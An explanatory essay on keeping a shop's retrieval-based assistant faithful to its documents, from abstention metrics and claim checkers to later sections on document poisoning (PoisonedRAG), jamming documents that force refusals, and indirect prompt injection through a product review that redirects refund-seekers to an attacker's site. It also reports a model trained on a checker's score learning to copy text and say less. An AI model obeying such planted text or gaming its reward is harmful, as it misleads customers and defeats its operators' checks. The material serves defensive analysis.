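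hallucination rate = W / (W + A)

The leading models differ widely in how readily they guess, and a very low rate is now possible. In March 2026 the lowest rate on record was 22%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. In October, Artificial Analysis reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

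The 4% rate for Gemini 4 Argon leaves out every question the model answers correctly. This is one reason the shop can't assume the model would invent an answer for only 4% of the questions that the shop's pages don't cover. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 5 and declines 5. Its rate is 50%. Another answers 20 correctly, guesses wrongly on 8 and declines 72, so its rate is only 10% even though it gives more wrong answers. PFaithBench's percentages measure something else, because it divides by all the items with insufficient context and counts correct answers from memory as errors.

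More fundamentally, the two tests require different judgements. In AA-Omniscience, the model has to judge whether it remembers a fact, while the shop's assistant has to judge whether a passage contains one. The passage itself can also change the model's behaviour. Gemma gave wrong answers far more often with insufficient context, while the models Zhou and colleagues tested became more reluctant to answer. A model that rarely guesses from memory may also be good at spotting a gap in a returns policy, but these figures can't confirm it.

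The shop can find out by deleting one rule at a time from each of its policy pages and asking the same question with and without the rule. Someone should read the shortened pages first, since the PFaithBench students found that more than a fifth of such deletions had not worked.

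## Checks that do not depend on the model obeying

Even a model that usually follows the instruction will sometimes answer from a passage that is related to the question but doesn't answer it. A developer can use other software to check whether the passages answer the question before the model responds, or to check the response before the customer sees it. Both checks work even when the model doesn't follow the instruction. A developer can also train the model to decline when the passages don't contain the answer. This makes the model more likely to follow the instruction, but it still depends on the model's behavior.

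### Judging the passages first

Joren and colleagues prompted a language model to rate whether a context is sufficient without seeing any answer. The rater must first list the questions that someone would have to settle beforehand, including any assumptions and arithmetic. It then answers each one and outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. For the opened headphones, the list might include "Does the passage cover opened goods?" The answer is no, so the rater should output 0. The shop's software can then send "I don't know" without asking the assistant.

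Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the context was sufficient in 93% of 115 human-labelled cases when the prompt included a worked example, and in 87% without one. With the example, it made eight mistakes, half of which were rating insufficient contexts as sufficient. At those error rates, with 800 answerable questions and 200 unanswerable ones, it would let through about 15 of the unanswerable questions and block about 50 of the answerable ones. Eight mistakes are too few for precise estimates, and the researchers had chosen difficult cases. The instruction to abstain may also lead the assistant to decline some of the 15.

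Like the assistant, the rater can miss the difference between "opened" and "unopened". But its task is arguably easier, because it doesn't also have to write a helpful reply.

Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining every time the rater outputs 0, because the models they tested answered 35–62% of questions correctly with insufficient context. They combine the rater's output with the model's confidence in its answer. For commercial models, they ask for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, then estimates the chance that the answer is wrong:

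p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^-(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × S))

S is the rater's 1 or 0, and the researchers fit the three weights to answers already marked right or wrong. The system abstains if the estimate is above a threshold that the developer sets.

Rashtchian and Juan measure coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. If an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 63 right, its coverage is 70% and its selective accuracy is 90%. Adding the rater's output improved selective accuracy by 2–10% over confidence alone. Gemma 27B showed no gain on one difficult set of questions, where it got only 18.4% right overall and the fitted weight for the rater was zero. The comparison doesn't show how much the method adds to a good abstention clause.

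The shop is better off simply having the assistant abstain whenever the rater outputs 0. Joren and colleagues count a correct answer from memory as a success, but the shop doesn't want the assistant to answer questions about its policies from memory. The combined score could also let the assistant answer the question about opened headphones because it was confident, and Muhamed and colleagues found that models report the highest confidence for most of their replies.

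### Testing each claim in the answer

A checker can also examine the finished answer. *VeriCite* (2025) splits an answer into statements and pairs each with the passages it cites. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then decides whether the passages support the statement, contradict it or do neither. *RT4CHART* (Yu, 2026) uses the labels "entailed", "contradicted" and "baseless", and traces each label to the words that led to it.

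At the shop, "We don't take back opened goods" is baseless, and "You can return unopened headphones within 60 days" is contradicted. The checker first has to expand short replies, such as "Yes, within 30 days", into full claims. If a claim fails, the software can delete it, ask for a new answer or send "I don't know". But the checker can't help a customer when the assistant answers "I don't know" to a question it could have answered, because that reply contains no claim about the goods to check.

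Even a leading model makes many mistakes as a checker. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave GPT-6 Astra 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. They scored it on balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims approved + share of unsupported claims rejected)

GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8% averaged over 11 datasets, compared with 50% for random guessing. It approved 28 of the 198 unsupported claims (14.1%) and, by the study's totals, rejected about 79 of the 297 supported ones (27%). With more reasoning, it scored about the same (74.1%).

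If the shop's assistant makes 1,000 claims and 50 are unsupported, a checker with these rates would stop 43 of the 50 but also reject about 250 supported claims. The shop's false alarm rate would probably be lower, because many of the test claims came from summaries of news and meetings, while the shop's passage is a single sentence.

A checking model's accuracy depends heavily on the material it checks. In *HalluGuard* (2025), the open model Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 60.2% on one dataset of expert questions and 85.9% on RAGTruth, which contains answers from RAG systems. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) reviewed its own use of GPT-5.2 as a judge and found the model 99% accurate, though part of the task was comparing answers with a reference, which is easier.

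Adding a second checker may help less than expected. Jev, which Do Rosario and Atef also tested, outputs a label and a probability but no text. It costs about 5 cents per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra, and had nearly the same balanced accuracy. But it approved 46 of the unsupported claims, including 24 of the 28 that GPT-6 Astra approved. If the developer had required both models to approve a claim, adding Jev would have stopped only 4 more unsupported claims.

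Invented errors make a checker look better than it is. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared checkers by F1 score, which combines the share of errors a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are right. One checker scored 0.996 on errors a model made on request, but no checker reached 0.7 on errors models made naturally. The best checker on the researchers' own dataset, an older model called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of its alarms were false. Its F1 score fell from 0.71 on contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000. The shop should therefore test its checker on mistakes its assistant has actually made.

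Some of the checkers' apparent errors may be errors in the human labels. Individual annotators in that study were only about 77% accurate, so the researchers collected several votes for each item. When Yu had existing test data relabelled, the new labels showed about 1.7 times as many hallucinations as the old ones.

### Quotations that software can match

Ordinary software can check whether a quotation is exact by searching the passage for the same words, so the check needs no judgement. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) required a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation after every claim. When they only asked for this in the prompt, the two small models they tested often misquoted by a few words. A stricter version made inexact quotations impossible by letting the model choose only tokens that continued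 text in the document. The small Pleias-RAG models, described in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025), write references and literal quotations as part of the answer because their developers found that matching an answer to its sources afterwards was unreliable.

Yeginbergen and colleagues also tried repairing inexact quotations. Their software looked for the most similar text in the document and accepted it if the similarity was at least 0.7:

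similarity = number of words in both texts / number of words in either text

This would be risky for the shop. If the assistant misquotes the passage as "Customers may return opened goods within 30 days", the misquotation and the real sentence have 7 words in common out of 9, a similarity of 0.78. The software would replace the misquotation with the real sentence and leave the false claim beside it. Exact matching would reject the misquotation.

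A quotation can match a document exactly and still be the wrong evidence. On general questions, the overlap between Qwen3-8B's quotations and the right evidence had an F1 score of 12.8 with the prompt alone, 55.1 with forced copying and 61.9 with repair. On biomedical questions, which came with five documents on average, the scores were only 6.2, 17.4 and 24.2.

A citation also doesn't prove that the model used the source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that on questions based on Wikipedia, about one in seven citations was unfaithful because the model had written its answer first and then attached a passage that looked close enough. If the passage supports the answer, the customer is unaffected, but the shop can't assume that editing the page will change the answer.

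If a customer asks about returning opened headphones, the shop's assistant might write "You can return them within 30 days" and quote, word for word, a passage about unopened goods. A check that the quotation appears in the supplied documents would pass this answer. To catch the error, the shop would also need to check that the passage supports the claim, or rely on the customer to read the quotation carefully.

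### Training the model to decline

Zhang and colleagues used the paired contexts of PFaithBench to train small open models with reinforcement learning. Their method samples several replies to each prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. The rewards were:

| Reply | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | -1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | -1 |
| "I don't know" | -1 | +1 |

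If the model samples four replies about the opened headphones and only one is "I don't know", the average reward is -0.5. The abstention's reward is 1.5 points above that average, so it becomes more likely, and the three fabrications become less likely.

The rewards also determine how sure the model should be before it answers. Let s be the probability that the context is sufficient and r the chance of a correct answer if it is. Answering has the higher expected reward when:

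s × r - (1 - s) > (1 - s) - s

which simplifies to s > 2/(3 + r). If r is 0.8, the model should answer whenever it is more than about 53% sure that the context is sufficient. A shop that considers fabrications much worse than lost answers would want a higher threshold, and so a larger penalty for answering from insufficient context.

Zhang and colleagues trained some models on both a sufficient and an insufficient context for each question. For others, they took all the sufficient contexts from one kind of question and all the insufficient ones from another. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B, with over-answering first and over-abstention second.

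| Training data | Questions needing several passages | Questions needing one passage |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.6%, 6.5% | 45.4%, 6.0% |
| Both contexts for each question | 18.1%, 10.6% | 13.7%, 7.7% |
| Sufficient contexts only for several-passage questions, insufficient only for one-passage questions | 63.4%, 2.6% | 1.4%, 61.7% |
| The reverse | 3.3%, 95.6% | 83.2%, 1.1% |

With paired contexts, over-answering fell by more than two-thirds for both kinds of question, and over-abstention rose only slightly. The model trained on mismatched data learned to decide whether to answer by the kind of question rather than by what the context contained. A shop could make the same mistake by training its assistant on answerable questions about returns and unanswerable ones about gift cards. The assistant might then answer every question about returns, including the one about opened headphones.

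Over-answering also fell, from 45.9% to 11.0%, on a dataset that Zhang and colleagues had not used for training. Training on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples gave roughly the best results, while a model trained only on answerable ones answered more than 99% of the unanswerable questions.

Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data can make a model abstain less often and give more wrong answers. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 example answers, 400 of which they had replaced with "I don't know" because the context was insufficient. On questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that often requires facts from several passages, abstentions fell from 9.2% to 2% and wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%.

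The mix of examples probably explains part of this. The rater judged only 44% of that source's contexts sufficient, so roughly 700 of the 2,000 examples would still have taught the model to answer from insufficient context. The researchers also kept the version of the model with the most correct answers, which favours versions that guess.

Later training can undo gains in correct refusals. Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, trained a small Llama 2 model to recognise insufficient contexts. Its correct refusals rose from 58.3% to 84.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 79.3% to 52.4%. More training on ordinary questions restored that accuracy to 77% but cut correct refusals to 20.9%. Training with examples that taught the model to follow every instruction in a prompt raised the two figures to 93% and 79.7%. A shop that adjusts its assistant's model for some other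 purpose should retest its refusals.

Using a claim checker's score as the training reward can teach a model to copy more and say less. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that a checker marked as supported. The share of copied text in its answers rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. A shop assistant trained this way might answer the customer with the opened box by repeating the sentence about unopened goods, which would receive the full reward without helping the customer.

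Pham and colleagues then gave credit only to supported sentences that the model had not copied and that added information beyond the question. In the median test, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

### A false passage passes every check

Suppose a customer asks about unopened headphones when the 30-day passage is out of date. The rater outputs 1, because the passage gives a definite answer. The assistant replies that the customer has 30 days, as it was trained to. The claim checker finds the reply supported, and the quotation matches word for word. None of these methods catches the error, because they compare the question or the answer with the context without checking whether the context is true.

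In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to support its answers with exact quotations. They warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true", according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

Training a model to keep to its documents can make it repeat more of their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on passages that contradicted known facts. It gave the passage's false answer 29.6% of the time before the paired training and 47.0% afterwards.

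## When the supplied documents are false

Suppose that the shop used to accept unopened goods for 60 days, cut the period to 30, and left the old page in the index. A customer asks how long they have to return unopened headphones, and the retriever finds the old page:

> Customers may return unopened goods within 60 days.

An assistant that follows both clauses perfectly will repeat the error, because the passage contains an answer. The customer posts the headphones back on day 45, and the shop refuses them.

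Suppose the shop deleted the old page, but an outsider posted the same sentence on a public help forum that the shop also indexes. The model receives the same prompt as before, so it is just as likely to promise 60 days. But this case is harder for the shop to deal with. An outdated page usually states something that was once true, and staff can find it by checking their own files. An attacker chooses the question and the false answer, and can write the passage to fit both.

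### A planted passage that fits the question

A false passage can still be sufficient context, and a poisoned document may answer the question more directly than the genuine ones. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how many episodes are in the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire*. The right answer in the paper's data is 23. The closest match among the genuine passages was a note about audience ratings, which doesn't answer the question. A planted passage giving the number as 24 matched the question more closely, so the retriever ranked it first.

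A model that follows the abstention clause replies "I don't know" when it has only the note about ratings, but answers 24 when it also has the planted passage. The shop has the same weakness wherever its pages don't answer a customer's question. For example, none of them covers opened goods, so a planted passage promising a full refund on opened headphones would be the only one that answers a customer who asks about returning them.

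Su and colleagues' results fit this account. On HotpotQA questions, five of the six models they tested abstained less often when given a planted passage than when given the closest genuine one. GPT-4 abstained on 10% of the questions with the planted passage and 33% with the genuine one.

The model's confidence doesn't reveal the attack either. *When Context Bites* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B assigned higher probabilities to the words of its answers when the context contained planted text. Ten sampled answers to the same question also converged on the attacker's answer. A developer who repeats each question and looks for disagreement would therefore find less of it during an attack.

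### Five planted texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) is the best-known measurement of this threat. The attacker picks a question and a false answer in advance, such as "Who runs OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and can add a few texts to the document store. The attacker can't read the other documents or send questions to the model. In the harder version, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever.

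This requires modest access. An attacker can edit an article if the store comes from Wikipedia, or publish a page if it comes from the web. Tampering with a company's private files would require an insider.

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question and counted how often the model gave the attacker's answer. These are the results for the harder version:

| Source of questions | Genuine passages in the store | Success with GPT-4 | Range across eight models |
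|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93% | 93–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 92% | 89–96% |

The prompt already told the model to answer "given the information in those contexts" and to say "I don't know" if it could not find the answer. It didn't say to use *only* the contexts, but adding that restriction would hardly have helped, because the false answer was in them. This is direct evidence that an instruction to answer from supplied documents does not protect a system from planted ones.

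The size of the store gave little protection because the model receives only the passages the retriever returns. The system retrieved five passages per question, and nearly all of them were planted. When the researchers set the number of planted passages among the five on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one, 76% with two and 100% with five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs only one planted text per question.

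The success rates are slightly too high, because the automatic check counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer as a success. In one such reply, GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber. When people checked GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions, the rate was 92% instead of 97%.

The models in this study are from 2023 or earlier, but newer ones are not obviously safer. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 nearly always repeated a single false sentence from the supplied documents, even when it wasn't told to answer only from them.

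Rating the passages for relevance first doesn't solve the problem. Zou and colleagues also attacked CRAG, a system that assesses the quality of retrieved texts before using them, and succeeded 74% to 78% of the time. The planted texts were relevant, so such a check would reject few of them.

### Altered passages and misleading web pages

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used a prompt closer to the shop's, which told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Fasolino retrieved three passages for each question and altered some of them, for instance by changing "over 13,000 miles" to "over 3,000 miles". Like an outdated page, an altered passage is fluent and on topic but has one wrong detail.

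| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Replies repeating a false detail | Replies declining to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The second column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passages, and refusals count as lost answers. The last two columns cover all questions. They overlap because the model also declined to commit to an answer in more than half of the replies that repeated a false detail.

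The model refused much more often than it repeated the falsehood, but that result is probably less encouraging than it looks. Some of the edits produced obvious nonsense, such as an Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany", and an unaltered passage could contradict an altered one. The shop's 60-day sentence is neither obvious nonsense nor contradicted by another passage. The percentages are also rough, because the test used only 37 different questions.

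Fasolino's control tests are more informative. When told to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any documents. Given the usual instruction and three true but unrelated passages, it declined to answer every time. It followed the restriction completely, and a model that doesn't use its knowledge to fill a gap is unlikely to use it to correct a false passage.

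Supplied documents can be false even when no attacker is involved. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking whether various medical treatments work and giving them web pages that human assessors had labelled helpful or harmful. Harmful pages were those that contradicted the medical consensus. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the consensus for 27 neutrally worded questions.

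| Document supplied | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 70.4% |
| One helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| One harmful page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 36.0% |

Amirshahi and colleagues found that a single harmful page made all three models much less accurate than having no page at all, on a subject where developers specifically train models to resist misinformation. GPT-5 did only a little better than GPT-4.1. But the models could stay accurate if the retrieved documents included helpful pages too.

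### Telling the model to doubt its documents

If the model trusts false documents too readily, a developer might tell it to be sceptical. Su and colleagues compared three prompts on multiple-choice questions, each with one true option, one false option and "I don't know". The neutral prompt asked for an answer based on the context. The trusting prompt told the model to be "faithful and trusting to the given context rather than your own judgment". The doubting prompt let the model mark the context as incorrect and choose an answer by its own judgement.

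The table gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly on Natural Questions, in the order neutral, doubting, trusting.

| Model | One false passage | One true passage | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33, 79, 5 | 98, 96, 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 58, 86, 25 | 98, 98, 98 | 94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49, 87, 18 | 90, 96, 99 | 92 |
| Llama 3 70B | 49, 65, 21 | 98, 98, 99 | 90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35, 44, 28 | 95, 99, 97 | 80 |
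| GPT-3.5 | 48, 37, 33 | 98, 99, 99 | 91 |

The doubting prompt helped every model except GPT-3.5, and it helped the stronger models most. But even with that prompt, every model did worse with a false passage than with no passage. The trusting prompt, the closest of the three to a restriction clause, made every model more likely to accept the falsehood.

When the passage was true, doubt cost almost nothing. If p is the share of questions that come with a false passage, the doubting prompt gives GPT-4 more correct answers than the trusting one when:

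p × (79 - 5) > (1 - p) × (99 - 96)

which means that p must be above 3/77, or about 4%. On these figures, a developer who suspects that one passage in 20 is false should choose the doubting prompt.

But these figures are a poor guide for the shop. The models could already answer about 90% of the questions without the passage, so they could check it against what they had learned in training. They can't do that with the shop's private rules. The test also leaves out the case that should worry the shop most, where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. If the shop really did offer 60 days, a sceptical model might still answer 30 because it has seen that figure elsewhere. ClashEval gives some reason to expect this, since GPT-4 used the document less when prompted to use its own judgement.

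When GPT-4 had only the closest genuine passage for a HotpotQA question, which often lacked the answer, the doubting prompt also cut its abstentions from 33% to 8% and raised its correct answers from 63% to 85%. GPT-4 was mostly right to answer, but the shop would still count this as leakage.

*DisarmRAG* (2025) made a similar comparison using open questions instead of multiple choice. It repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with a prompt that asked only for a short answer based on the contexts, then replaced the request for brevity with one or two other sentences. The first told the model to check the context for false information, and the second to use real-world knowledge.

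| Model | Short answer only | Check the context | Check the context and use real-world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 61% | 44% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81% | 51% | 24% |
| Qwen-Max | 89% | 39% | 27% |

These are the attacker's success rates, so lower is better. The second sentence contradicts a restriction clause, so a developer can't sensibly use both. The request to check the context is compatible with the clause, but a model that follows the clause can check a passage only against the other passages. In the shop's case, there may be no other passages.

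### Documents that make the assistant refuse

An attacker may want to stop the assistant from giving a useful answer. In 2024, Avital Shafran, Roei Schuster and Vitaly Shmatikov described an attack they called jamming. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) explains that the attacker adds "blocker" documents that make the system abstain or fail to answer a chosen question. A competitor could use this to make the shop's assistant reply "I don't know" whenever a customer asks about returns, even though the right page is in the index.

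In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested three jamming methods on five standard question sets. One method places an instruction in the document. Of the other two, one made the system refuse 62% to 99% of the chosen questions, depending on the set, and the other made it refuse 35% to 80%.

The abstention clause can't prevent this, because the attacker wants the assistant to refuse. The attack is also hard to notice, because staff who read the logs will see an assistant that appears careful, and a claim checker has no claim to test. A rise in refusals could be a clue, but Fasolino's model also refused every question when the passages were only irrelevant, so the shop couldn't tell an attack from a bad search without looking at the retrieved documents.

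### Controlling and recording what enters the index

The most direct defence is to limit who can add documents. The shop could let only named staff edit the pages that the assistant uses for policy questions, and keep reviews and forum posts in a separate index. This works if those staff are honest and nobody steals their accounts. It doesn't protect against the old 60-day page, which an authorised employee wrote. A system that searches the open web can't use this defence, because anyone can publish there.

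Records of origin help with both problems. If each passage carries its source, author and date, the retriever can rank the shop's own pages above a forum post and a new page above an old one. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a system that factors the source's authority into its search ranking. Such a system depends on authoritative sources usually being right and on attackers being unable to forge the record or get into a trusted source. The old returns page would pass a check of its source, so the shop also needs to record each rule's expiry date or delete old pages promptly.

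### Comparing sources

With several sources, the system can look for agreement. Suppose that three sources are each wrong 10% of the time and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them are wrong is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time, even if every wrong source gives the same wrong answer. But if two of the sources copied the third, all three are wrong together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Five passages planted by one attacker are likewise, in effect, five copies of one source.

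Most of the shop's passages on a topic can be false even if nobody has attacked it. If the 60-day rule also appeared in the list of common questions, on the delivery page and in an old newsletter, and staff updated only the returns page, then three of the four passages are wrong, and a system that follows the majority will reject the correct one.

Several defences automate the comparison. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which limits the influence of any one passage. AstuteRAG compares the passages with what the model learned in training. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that runs before the model answers. The filter feeds each passage, along with the question, to a separate model, measures how the passage changes that model's hidden state, and removes passages whose effect is far from the majority's.

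Quan and colleagues compared these methods using Llama-3.1-8B, giving the model ten passages, one of which was planted. Each cell gives the accuracy without an attack, followed by the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78%, 38% | 76%, 51% |
| RobustRAG | 67%, 6% | 55%, 23% |
| AstuteRAG | 80%, 14% | 71%, 19% |
| RAGSentinel | 71%, 3% | 61%, 6% |

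RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks, but when there was no attack, it lowered accuracy by 7 points on one set of questions and 15 on the other. RobustRAG lowered accuracy even more on HotpotQA, probably because those questions often need facts from several passages and RobustRAG processes each passage separately. AstuteRAG kept most of its accuracy, but it relies on what the model learned in training, so it would be of little use for the shop's private rules.

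RAGSentinel's guarantee requires that fewer than half of the retrieved passages be planted. It also requires that false passages affect the separate model differently from true ones. In tests with Mistral-7B and ten passages, the attack succeeded less than 14% of the time with one or two planted passages. With five planted, accuracy on Natural Questions dropped to 31%. In the main PoisonedRAG experiments, nearly all of the retrieved passages were planted, so the first requirement was not met.

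Retrieving more passages does not reliably restore that majority. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 50, with five still planted, the attack succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026), a comparison of 432 system configurations, found that retrieving more passages also raises the chance of including a planted one.

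Adding true documents that answer the question works better. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues did this on Natural Questions, the success rate of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% with a medium number of extra texts and to 3% with a large number. The success rate of the strongest attack they tested, which was designed to need only one planted text, fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. The shop could do the same by stating its returns period on many pages, but it would have to update all of them whenever the period changed, and each page it missed would become another outdated document.

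### Filtering by appearance and tracing errors

Other filters look for signs that a text is artificial, but they work only if planted text differs from ordinary text. Zou and colleagues found that a standard measure of how unnatural a text is could not catch most planted texts without also flagging many genuine ones. Removing exact duplicates made no difference. They also reworded the customer's question before the search, so that a passage written for the original wording might no longer match, but this reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, filters designed to detect planted texts had a negligible effect on most attacks. Combining detection with changes to the prompt or the system worked better but gave only partial protection.

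When an answer is wrong, the shop can try to trace it to a document. Tran and colleagues describe tools that estimate which retrieved document contributed most to the error, so that staff can remove it. They point out that these tools don't prevent failures and can diagnose one only after someone notices it.

That may take a while, because a planted document can leave almost every other answer unchanged. In the harder version of the PoisonedRAG attack, the planted texts did not change the answer to any of 1,000 other questions, so the shop is unlikely to find a planted document by testing a few questions at random. It can list the questions where a wrong answer would do it the most harm and have staff write the correct answers from the current policy, without consulting the index. Whenever the documents change, it can check the assistant's answers against the staff's.

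## Why the instruction does not stop malicious commands

A poisoned document misleads the model about facts, whereas a prompt injection makes it follow a command from someone with no authority over the system.

In a direct injection, the user types the command. In an indirect injection, someone else puts it in a document, which the system retrieves while helping an innocent user. NIST (2025), the US agency for technical standards, distinguishes the two by what the attacker controls. A direct attacker only needs to be able to send the assistant messages, while an indirect attacker needs control over something the system will read, such as a web page. A shop that indexes its product reviews gives that control to anyone who can post one. Indirect attacks also differ in that the victim is often the user.

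The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), December 2025). At first, most researchers assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. It showed that text on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open, and it compared letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run a stranger's program. It also warned that people may rely too much on such assistants because the answers come with sources.

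The person who writes the command may mean no harm. OWASP (2024), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives the example of an employer who puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written with AI. An applicant who uses a model to tailor a CV to the advertisement triggers the instruction without knowing it is there.

### A review addressed to the model

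Suppose the customer with the opened headphones asks how to get a refund, and the retriever finds the sentence about unopened goods and a review of the headphones. After a remark about the sound, the reviewer tells the assistant to send anyone who wants a refund to a website that the reviewer controls.

The shop's instruction specifies where the assistant should get its facts, but not whose commands it should follow. If the assistant sends the customer to the reviewer's website, it has arguably complied with the restriction clause, because the address is in a passage. The abstention clause may not apply either, since one of the passages now seems to answer the question. The assistant can therefore follow the attacker's command without breaking the shop's instruction.

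A claim checker might not flag the address, because the address appears in the supplied text. But it could catch a command to write something that no passage supports. Such a command conflicts with the restriction clause, so the model has to follow one or the other. The shop wrote its instruction to deal with missing answers, so the wording gives no guidance on which to follow.

Tran and colleagues distinguish planted documents that contain misleading evidence from those that contain instructions. A document that states the wrong returns period changes the answers to questions about returns, but one that contains a command can change the answer to any question that brings it into the prompt. The command can also affect anything else the assistant can do.

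NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* illustrates this with an application that answers questions about people's favourite books, using facts collected through a web form. One person submits a command instead of a title, and the assistant then names *The Divine Comedy* as the favourite of someone who had chosen Sherlock Holmes. NVIDIA also describes the application as a good use of retrieval because retrieved facts reduce hallucination. The same store of documents can make ordinary answers more accurate and deliver one person's command to other people.

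It can be hard to tell a command from a false statement. A review that says the shop handles refunds on the attacker's website contains no command, but it could have the same effect as one. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people with plausible stories) more than simple attempts to override the rules. A model that ignored every imperative sentence would still be vulnerable to these attacks.

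### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on a faithfulness instruction for security has four premises:

1. The instruction treats the context as trustworthy.
2. Malicious text arrives inside that context or from the user.
3. The instruction and the malicious text reach the model in one sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces which of them prevails.
4. An attacker adapts to a safeguard, while an ordinary gap in the documents does not.

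A measured fall in fabrication is therefore no evidence that an assistant resists attacks. Most attacks may still fail, but the shop can't learn how its assistant will respond to a malicious review by testing it on questions about opened headphones.

Each premise has a reasonable objection, and some of the objections point to useful defences.

### Whether the instruction trusts the context

In the restriction clause, the shop trusts the passages only as a source of facts. It doesn't tell the model to obey them, and a well-trained model may ignore a command in a review even without being told to. The premise is therefore too strong if it means the shop has given reviewers the right to command its assistant.

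An attacker can do damage even if the model trusts the supplied documents only for facts and ignores any commands in them. If a document says that customers get refunds at the attacker's website and the model accepts this as fact, it will send customers there.

The shop could also add to the instruction that the passages are reference material, that some come from strangers, and that the model must not follow any commands in them. This is sensible, but it is a separate safeguard with a different purpose. A test of unanswerable questions doesn't measure whether it works.

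Such a sentence works better if the text it refers to is marked. David C says that marking the sections that contain data can make injection harder, and that even putting outside text between XML tags (labels that show where a text begins and ends) can help. In the best-known study of this, *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft marked untrusted text in several ways and told the model what the marks meant. The success rate of their attacks on OpenAI's GPT models fell from more than 50% to less than 2%.

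Changing only the prompt produced this large improvement, so developers can do much better than the shop's two sentences. But Hines and colleagues did not test attacks redesigned to get past the marks.

### Where malicious text can come from

If the shop keeps reviews out of the index, an indirect injection has no obvious way to reach the assistant. This also helps against planted documents and is probably the cheapest improvement available to the shop. But it has nothing to do with the faithfulness instruction, and it isn't possible for an assistant whose job is to read reviews or incoming emails.

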